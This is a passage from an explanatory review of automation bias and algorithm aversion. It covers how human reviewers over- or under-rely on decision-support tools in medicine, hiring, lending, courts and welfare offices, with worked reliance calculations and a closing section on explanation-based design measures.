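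These were students earning course credit, and missing a gauge put no one in danger. Professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down the engine. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

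### Complacency as a way of dividing attention

Researchers use "complacency" for people's tendency to notice fewer faults when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to how people divide their attention rather than to laziness, which the word suggests. They found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, when students operated a joystick while monitoring gauges with an automated aid, the joystick needed constant attention, and the gauges seemed to need less because the aid was monitoring them too.

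It makes sense to pay less attention to something that rarely goes wrong. Suppose that one in 50 high fraud scores is mistaken and that a thorough check takes half an hour. A caseworker would need, on average, 25 hours of checking to find one mistake. If the tool improved so that only one in 200 was mistaken, he would need 100 hours. He would notice the lost time every day, but the checks would only occasionally help a claimant. A more accurate tool can therefore give operators less reason to check it and make them more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

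### Not checking, and disregarding the evidence

The caseworker might follow a wrong score without opening the file, or he might read the file, see that the suspicious deposit was an insurance payout, and follow the score anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first *weak* automation bias and regard it as something like negligence. They call the second, in which the operator defers to the tool after looking at evidence against it, *strong* automation bias.

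One cited example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3% in simple scenarios, compared with no advice. Students made errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

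Their main example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own estimate with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a tool should be judged by whether it matches the tool's real abilities, not by how confident the operator feels. They are replying to the objection that the pathologists may have been unsure of their first estimates, in which case deferring to a tool that had served them well could have been reasonable, even if it sometimes turned out badly. They imagine a loan officer who doubts his own judgement but knows that the scoring tool has seen few applicants with irregular incomes. His doubts would not excuse him for following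 the tool on such an applicant.

This works for the loan officer because he knows about a specific weakness, but nothing suggests that the pathologists knew which of the AI's estimates to distrust. A difference of nine among 67 changes could also easily be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that they deferred too much.

Jovchevski and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants saw another player's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when encouraged by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. Participants may have assumed that an AI knew something they didn't, but the label gave them no good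 reason to think so.

Whether someone shows automation bias depends on what they could reasonably have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could recognise, without unreasonable effort, that it contradicts the decision aid's output. They would not attribute a reviewer's mistakes to automation bias if the workload left no time to open the files. An employer who calls such mistakes "bias" is treating a staffing problem as a fault in the reviewer.

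### What makes operators follow wrong advice

High workload is one cause of over-reliance, but people also over-rely on tools when they have only one task. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in single tasks such as interpreting heart traces. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates were much further off when they did. Counting only how often staff followed wrong advice would have missed this effect.

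The form of the advice also seems to matter. Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when a tool recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis, and more when it doesn't show users a confidence level for each case. By that reasoning, showing the caseworker "hold payment" is riskier than listing two bank deposits that don't match the claim.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers, can favour either the tool or the operator. A caseworker who sees the score of 87 before opening the file may read two recent moves as signs of fraud. Had he read the file first, he might have taken them as signs of a family that kept losing its home. But someone who forms an opinion first can hold on to it too firmly. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) examined four studies of medical diagnosis and found that clinicians reading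 MRI scans stuck to their own opinions strongly enough to undermine the AI's potential benefit.

People also make less effort when they share a task. Skitka found that students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had made many errors may have been looking for an excuse. In a later experiment, students working in pairs made about as many errors of either kind as those working alone, perhaps because each partner relied on the other as well as on the aid.

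Other researchers blame excessive trust in machines. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make mistakes, despite being told that it had made twice as many mistakes as they had. Skitka and her colleagues found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted errors of commission when the relevant information was easy to see, but only weakly when it took effort to obtain. Failure to check may therefore explain over-reliance when checking is hard, while excessive trust may explain it when the contradicting information is easy to see.

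Finally, an operator may follow advice he doesn't believe because overriding it is risky for him. If the caseworker pays a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, he will be on record as having ignored a score of 87, whereas if he holds an honest claim, he has followed the score like everyone else. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but preferred using them because the tools reduced their personal and professional risk. They don't count this as automation bias, since the cause is the institution's incentives and not the operator's trust. Training caseworkers to be more sceptical would do little here, because they already doubt the advice and follow it out of fear.

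### Rejecting advice that is right

In forecasting, researchers have often found that people rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's predictions or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

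Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. If a tool correctly clears a claimant but the caseworker investigates her on a hunch, she could miss her rent, just as she could if the caseworker had trusted a tool that wrongly flagged her. A survey of 240 firms, cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that many didn't use algorithms for forecasting and that the firms that did made fewer forecasting errors. Better-run firms may be more likely to use algorithms, so the survey doesn't prove that the algorithms caused the difference.

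The same person can trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, but operators see some kinds of mistakes more often than others. When a fraud score wrongly flags an honest claimant, she complains and the caseworker remembers it, but he may never find out that the score missed a forged payslip. After a year, he might distrust high scores, including correct ones, and still pay every low-scoring claim without opening the file.

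People's opinion of a tool can also differ from how they use it. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A manager who asked them whether they trusted the aid would probably have worried about under-reliance and missed their over-reliance.

Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse". They noted that it is hard to predict how much a particular person will rely on a tool, because trust, workload and risk interact and people differ widely. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance case by case.

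### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an operator must decide whether to pay or hold each of 1,000 claims, and each claim has one right answer. Working alone, he would get 800 right, while the aid gets 900 right. Their errors are independent, so the aid is right on 90% of the claims he would get right and 90% of those he would get wrong.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone right | 720 | 80 |
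| Operator alone wrong | 180 | 20 |

The decision-maker forms his own opinion before he sees the aid's advice. In 740 cases his answer matches the aid's, and he keeps it. In the other 260 he must choose between the two answers.

In the 180 cases that only the aid gets right, he adopts its advice 80% of the time, so he gains 144 correct decisions. In the 80 cases that only he gets right, he adopts the aid's wrong advice 60% of the time and loses 48. He makes 800 + 144 − 48 = 896 correct decisions, much better than the 800 he would have made alone but slightly worse than the aid's 900. Perfect reliance would have given 980, because both of them are wrong in only 20 cases.

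This operator over-relies and under-relies at the same time. He follows wrong advice 48 times and rejects right advice 36 times. Two ratios, for which Campagner and colleagues give the formulas, keep the two problems apart:

reliance on the aid = right advice adopted ÷ cases only the aid gets right = 144 ÷ 180 = 0.80

reliance on oneself = wrong advice rejected ÷ cases only the operator gets right = 32 ÷ 80 = 0.40

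Perfect reliance means a score of 1 on both ratios. An operator who always follows the aid scores 1 and 0, and one who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. An operator who tosses a coin whenever he and the aid disagree scores about 0.5 on both. More generally, the two ratios add up to 1 for anyone whose willingness to switch doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. The operator in the example has a total of 1.2, so he can tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

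To improve on the aid, he must catch more than 36 of its 80 correctable mistakes, because he loses 36 decisions by rejecting right advice. That requires a self-reliance ratio above 0.45, and his is 0.40. A human reviewer can therefore make the results worse. On these figures, the office would make four more correct decisions if it told him always to follow the aid, though nobody would then catch the 32 mistakes he does catch.

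Assuming independent errors is also generous, because a confusing file is likely to mislead both the operator and the aid. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, with the same individual accuracy, perfect reliance would give only 940 correct decisions. With the operator's two ratios, 888 decisions would be correct, further below the aid's 900.

### Why agreement and override rates can mislead

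Many organisations can easily count how often staff override a tool. The operator in the example overrides the aid in 68 of the 1,000 cases, and his final decision agrees with it in the other 932. The table compares him with two other operators who have the same initial accuracy and number of overrides.

| | The operator above | A more discerning operator | A less discerning operator |
|---|---|---|---|
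| Overrides | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Final agreement with the aid | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Right advice adopted, of 180 | 144 | 180 | 112 |
| Wrong advice adopted, of 80 | 48 | 12 | 80 |
| Reliance on the aid | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on oneself | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Correct decisions | 896 | 968 | 832 |

A manager who looked only at overrides would think all three worked equally well, although the best makes 136 more correct decisions than the worst. The worst overrides the aid only when the aid is right, so if the manager asked for more overrides, that person might reject even more good advice.

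Campagner and colleagues found a similar difference in four studies covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 real decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but how much the AI improved the decisions varied considerably. A clinician may agree with the AI because its advice changed their mind or because they had already reached the same conclusion.

To calculate the ratios, researchers need the correct answer and the answer the operator gave before he saw the advice. The benefits office probably has neither. The caseworker sees the score beside the claim from the start, and if he pays a fraudulent claim, nobody may discover it. The office could ask him to record an opinion before showing him the score, but this might make him hold on to that opinion more firmly and so change the behaviour the office wants to measure. The ratios also give all mistakes equal weight, although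 wrongly withholding someone's rent can be much worse than overpaying a claim by £20.

### How experience with a tool complicates experiments

An operator may use a tool differently on the hundredth day than on the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. The paper separates four effects, which a hypothetical trial in the benefits office can illustrate.

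After six months, caseworkers who have never had the tool decide 80% of claims correctly. Those who receive it for the first time that day get 88% right, so the *immediate effect* is a gain of eight points. Those who have had it all along get 84%, so the *habituation effect* is a loss of four points. These add up to the *global effect*, a gain of four points from using the tool throughout. A last group has used the tool until that day and now works without it. If they get 77% right, the *skilling effect* is a loss of three points, which suggests that they have become worse at deciding on their own.

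A one-day trial would have measured only the eight-point gain. But a longer trial can also mislead if the software decides at random, claim by claim, whether to show the score. Each caseworker then works sometimes with the tool and sometimes without it. His unassisted decisions may already reflect habits he formed while using the tool, and he gets less practice with it than he would in everyday work. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the estimated benefit is biased if results steadily improve or worsen with each earlier use of the tool.

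The proposed design randomises caseworkers instead of claims. Some caseworkers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. This allows researchers to estimate all four effects without bias, but it needs more participants and gives less precise results. It also assumes that caseworkers aren't influenced by their colleagues' experience with the tool, although in a real office, news of an absurd score could spread quickly.

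When the benefit shrinks over time, the total doesn't show why. Caseworkers may have started accepting everything the tool suggests, or they may have tired of its alerts and started ignoring them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them to find out. The two reliance ratios could also help if researchers recorded caseworkers' first opinions. Growing acceptance would lower reliance on oneself, and growing neglect would lower reliance on the aid.

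The timing of an aid's mistakes can also affect how much people rely on it. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which early errors by an algorithm led people to rely on it too little later. Two trials of the same tool could therefore reach different conclusions if the tool failed early in only one of them. The length of a trial matters too. Skitka's students used their aid for just over an hour, which shows that over-reliance can develop quickly but not what happens after a year.

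## What human review achieves in hospitals, hiring, lending, courts and welfare offices

Professionals sometimes do better than Skitka's students, who had no training in the work they were simulating. One of the clearest successes for people working with a decision-support tool comes from breast screening, but so does an experiment in which radiologists followed bad advice most of the time.

### Reading scans and tissue samples

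The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the AI-supported radiologists don't seem to have missed other tumours while detecting more at screening. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

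*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong advice affects radiologists' judgments. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

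| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the table can't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. The correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, and Sánchez points out that the planted errors were far more frequent than those of tools in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

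A tool can also mislead its users by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This test was also small and had an unusually high number of errors.

Experience seems to help, though perhaps not reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans without the software. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both with and without the software.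 But each figure is based on only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were clearly susceptible to automation bias.

The pathologists in the earlier example of strong automation bias used a real AI system with realistic faults. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) showed them the same 20 images twice, two weeks apart, and limited them to ten seconds each for half of the images.

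The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did. The same experts also made more harmful changes than helpful ones, but that count reflects only whether an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. An expert who changes an estimate from 30% to 24% when the truth is 26% halves her error but puts the sample on the wrong side of the threshold. Which measure matters more depends on what the hospital does with the estimate.

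Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. In their statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so someone who first said 40% and then saw the AI's 20% would typically end up near 30%. Under time pressure the two weights were almost equal (0.50 and 0.48). Poor AI estimates influenced the experts less, but still influenced them. No group repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates of the same image vary from day to day, so some of the harmful changes might have happened anyway.

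### Doctors and language models

A language model usually gives a doctor a conclusion instead of a mark on an image. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

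Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than those without it, though they took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. Physicians working with the model did not reliably beat the model alone in either trial.

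In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own. The study recorded their answers before and after they saw CORA's, which shows how the advice changed their accuracy. These are the 736 initial answers, calculated from the published counts.

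| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians adopted CORA's right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong, and kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA alone was right 644 times, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. They would have reached 94.0% if they had adopted all of CORA's right answers and kept all of their own. Both of their reliance ratios were about 0.64, so they could tell good advice from bad but still often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

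The citations seem to have affected whether physicians rejected CORA's wrong answers. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. This is only an association, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

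Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. In another randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and that those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly less well. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI.

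Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers tried to tell which notes were written by doctors who had a chatbot's help. They did little better than chance, and the paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence that doctors rejected the occasional wrong suggestion, since a doctor could accept a few of those without her notes looking different overall.

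### What happens to skill when the tool is absent

Doctors who get used to a tool may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspicious spots helps while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it.

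Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed *without* the software, before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors.

This is worrying, but the study can't establish that the doctors lost skill. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the two periods fell at different times of year. Once the centres had the software, the patients they examined with it may also have differed from those they examined without it. To isolate the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define, the researchers would have needed to compare these doctors with others who worked in the same months but had never used the software. Three months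 is also too short to show whether a decline lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on the question.

Even if the decline is real, hospitals may still be right to keep the software, because patients examined with it may be better off. The decline would harm patients whose doctor has to work without the software, for example because it has broken down or the doctor has moved to a clinic that can't afford it. It would also weaken the case for treating the doctor as a safeguard, since a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less likely to notice one that the software misses.

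### Recruiters, bankers and a discriminatory tool

People often expect human reviewers in hiring and lending to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

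The task was artificial but involved real money. The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, knowing that their pay would depend on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some professionals had no aid. Others saw grades from a "fair" model, which used age, education, income and an interview score, or from a "generic" model, which also used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

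The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

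The generic model still changed whom the professionals chose. Without an aid, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair model. With the generic model, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

People can resist a model a great deal and still pick up its bias, because a small influence is enough when it always points the same way. Suppose a tool raises the chance of choosing the man from 50% to 55% when a man and a woman are equally good. Over 1,000 such pairs, men would get about 550 jobs and women about 450. A recruiter who saw 12 of those pairs could not notice the difference, and could truthfully say that she often disagreed with the tool.

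The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, probably because the professionals could still see each applicant's nationality on the screen and many preferred applicants from their own country. People who can see a characteristic can still act on it after it has been removed from the model. The professionals' preferences affected their decisions about as much with either model as without one.

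This may not apply to real employers, because a recruiter who rejects a woman for a real job could face a complaint, whereas the professionals in the experiment risked nothing by discriminating and were paid for results. But a real employer may also lead recruiters to discriminate. The 13 participants in follow-up interviews saw themselves as representing their company's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

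An organisation that relies on individual reviewers to stop discrimination is therefore asking them to detect a pattern that is mostly invisible in single cases, and to do so without adding their own preferences. Someone has to test the tool before use and count the outcomes by group afterwards. Reviewing single cases can also hide a tool's poor accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before outsiders evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could calculate those figures.

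### Risk scores in courts and prisons

Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that an inmate will reoffend. According to earlier research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues think this suggests that officials defer to the tool too much.

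They may be right, but the two numbers don't prove it. The 3.2% has the usual weaknesses of an override rate, and it presumably includes many low-risk ratings that nobody had reason to dispute. A high-risk rating also doesn't mean that someone is certain to reoffend. If 5% of inmates reoffended overall, a group in which 18% did so would deserve more attention. The stronger criticism is that the system doesn't show officials the 18%. An official who believes that most high-risk inmates reoffend might keep someone in prison whom she would release if she knew the true figure.

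Experiments with similar tools have often found less deference. In one by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their own, but rarely did. Agudo and colleagues suggest two reasons, both of which distinguish the experiment from RisCanvi. The participants knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, and they had already committed to an answer. Catalan officials see the tool's rating first and press a button to confirm or modify it.

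To learn whether a tool improves judges' decisions, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without it, because counting overrides isn't enough. Imai and colleagues did this in a field experiment in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial and received an algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases. Because the same judge handled both kinds of case, the judge's general severity can't explain a difference between them. But advice in one case could still affect how the judge thought about the next. The researchers found no sign of this but, as Wang and Baiocchi note, acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it. Courts also have a problem that hospitals mostly don't. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended if released, so researchers can't tell who was detained unnecessarily.

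### Using advice selectively

Reviewers who often override an algorithm may still do so unevenly. In an experiment with risk scores, Green and Chen varied the defendants' race and found that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. Agudo and colleagues summarize this finding as participants agreeing with the algorithm when it confirmed their own prejudices.

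Gaudeul and colleagues place their work among several studies in which people relied on AI more when it supported what they already believed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this behaviour *selective adherence* in public-sector decisions. It is a fault when the belief is a stereotype, but an experienced caseworker who trusts a score more when it fits the file is using her expertise.

Selective use can turn an even-handed tool into an unfair process. Suppose that the benefits office's tool flags 100 claims in each of two districts, and 20 of the flags in each district are wrong. The caseworker thinks of one district as respectable, so a flag there surprises him, and he opens the file and catches 15 of the 20 mistakes. In the other district he expects flags, and he catches only 5. The tool treated the districts alike, but 5 honest claimants in the first and 15 in the second now face an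 investigation. His overall override rate is 10%, which his manager could easily take as a sign of careful review.

How common selective use of algorithmic advice is in welfare offices remains uncertain. In the Italian and German experiment, the professionals' preferences affected their choices to the same degree with or without a model. Researchers have also concentrated on other fields. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 149 were medical. In Poland's employment service, advisors could seldom use their power to override, which suggests that selective use may not be the main problem in some offices.

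### When people may adjust the advice

Letting people change a tool's output may make them more willing to use it but also make the output worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found both effects in an online experiment with 292 participants, mostly students, in Switzerland. Participants predicted how well American high school students had done in a maths test from nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's social position.

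Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust the estimate first. Because the choice was between a model and another person, the increase doesn't show how many people would have given up their own unaided judgement.

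The adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. Although reviewers are meant to correct bad estimates, participants changed the worst estimates less often than the better ones, and by smaller amounts when they did. They were still more confident in their predictions than participants who could not adjust anything (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

These results are less surprising given what the participants knew. They had the same nine facts as the model, most were unfamiliar with American schools, and they never learned whether a prediction had been right. An estimate 30 points too high would have looked no stranger to them than one 5 points too high. Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between greater use and lower accuracy probably depends on how reliable the tool is, how much expertise the reviewer has, and whether the reviewer has access to the information behind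 the advice.

### Why the results disagree

Whether people or the tool did better alone explains much of the disagreement between these studies. GPT-4 scored 92% on cases where physicians without it scored 74%, so most of the physicians' own contributions were likely to lower the score. CORA outscored the dermatologists by 17 points. When the gap is that wide, people can improve a great deal with the tool and still do worse than the tool alone. Better models will widen this gap. Chanda and colleagues gave the physicians answers from the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, but the same system running on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly.

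Researchers sometimes call a combination of human and tool synergistic if it does better than either alone. Wang and Baiocchi cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) among the research showing that people and algorithms can fail to achieve this. Whether the failure matters depends on the alternative. A hospital that can't let software diagnose patients by itself should compare doctors with the software to doctors without it, and by that standard the dermatologists gained almost 12 points. A benefits office that is thinking of adding a reviewer to an automatic system needs to compare the system with a reviewer to the system alone.

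It also matters whether the person knows something that the tool doesn't. In the hiring experiment and the prediction of test scores, researchers gave people and models the same information, which made the comparison clean but removed the best reason for having a reviewer. A caseworker, for example, can phone a claimant to ask about a suspicious deposit. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their value in judging an applicant's particular situation. Experiments with written medical cases have a similar limitation, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which findings to include. All these experiments may therefore underestimate what reviewers could add, but only if the reviewers have time to gather more information.

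Whether human review appears to work can depend on how often the tool is wrong, even if people respond to each error in the same way. The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time after good suggestions and 19.8% after bad ones. Because 30% of the suggestions in the experiment were bad, their overall accuracy was about 62%. If only 2% had been bad, it would have been about 79%, assuming the radiologists behaved the same way, although people check less when a tool is nearly always right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a similarly low error rate. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error. That is 0.2% of all readings, but one in ten of the software's mistakes. A hospital manager might reasonably be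 satisfied with the 0.2%, but the one-in-ten figure would matter more to a patient whose scan the software has misread.

Finally, checking and overriding a tool are harder in some settings than in others. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot again. To check a diagnosis from a language model, a physician may have to do much the same reasoning as she would have done without it. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea. Overriding can also have consequences for the person who does it. The recruiters and bankers freely ignored their models in an experiment where they had no manager and no one would ask them why. Catalan prison officials almost never depart from RisCanvi, and an official who lowers an inmate's rating may have to explain herself if he reoffends.

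## Design measures against over-reliance and how well they work

Prison officials in Catalonia see RisCanvi's rating before they have recorded their own judgement. A software designer could fairly easily hide the rating until the official has entered a view, or show the reasons behind it. It is harder to reduce officials' caseloads or make it safe for them to disagree with the tool. Researchers have mostly tested the software changes.

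### Explanations

An explanation should help an operator notice that advice is wrong. If the caseworker's screen attributes most of the score of 87 to two recent changes of address, and he knows that both followed evictions, he has a good reason to disregard the score. But giving reasons also makes a tool look competent, even when the reasons are poor. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of when to follow the tool. An explanation that raises their opinion of the tool makes them accept more of its advice, whether or not the advice is right.

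An experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, seems to show this happening. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was wrong half the time.

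Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Perceived transparency was also directly associated with fewer such mistakes (−0.255 in the statistical model), but its indirect association with more mistakes, through those two attitudes, was stronger (+0.428). Overall, perceived transparency was associated about equally with following wrong advice (0.173) and following right advice (0.174).

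This evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not the feeling of transparency, and people who already trust an AI may also find it clearer. The correlation between receiving explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The AI was also right only half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing, so participants had nothing to gain from following it.

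*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. Many earlier experiments did not meet this condition. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

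In an experiment testing the idea, people had to find the way out of a maze with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, and some participants also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but had no clear effect on small and medium ones. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help on mazes of any size, presumably because following the words was nearly as tedious as solving the maze.

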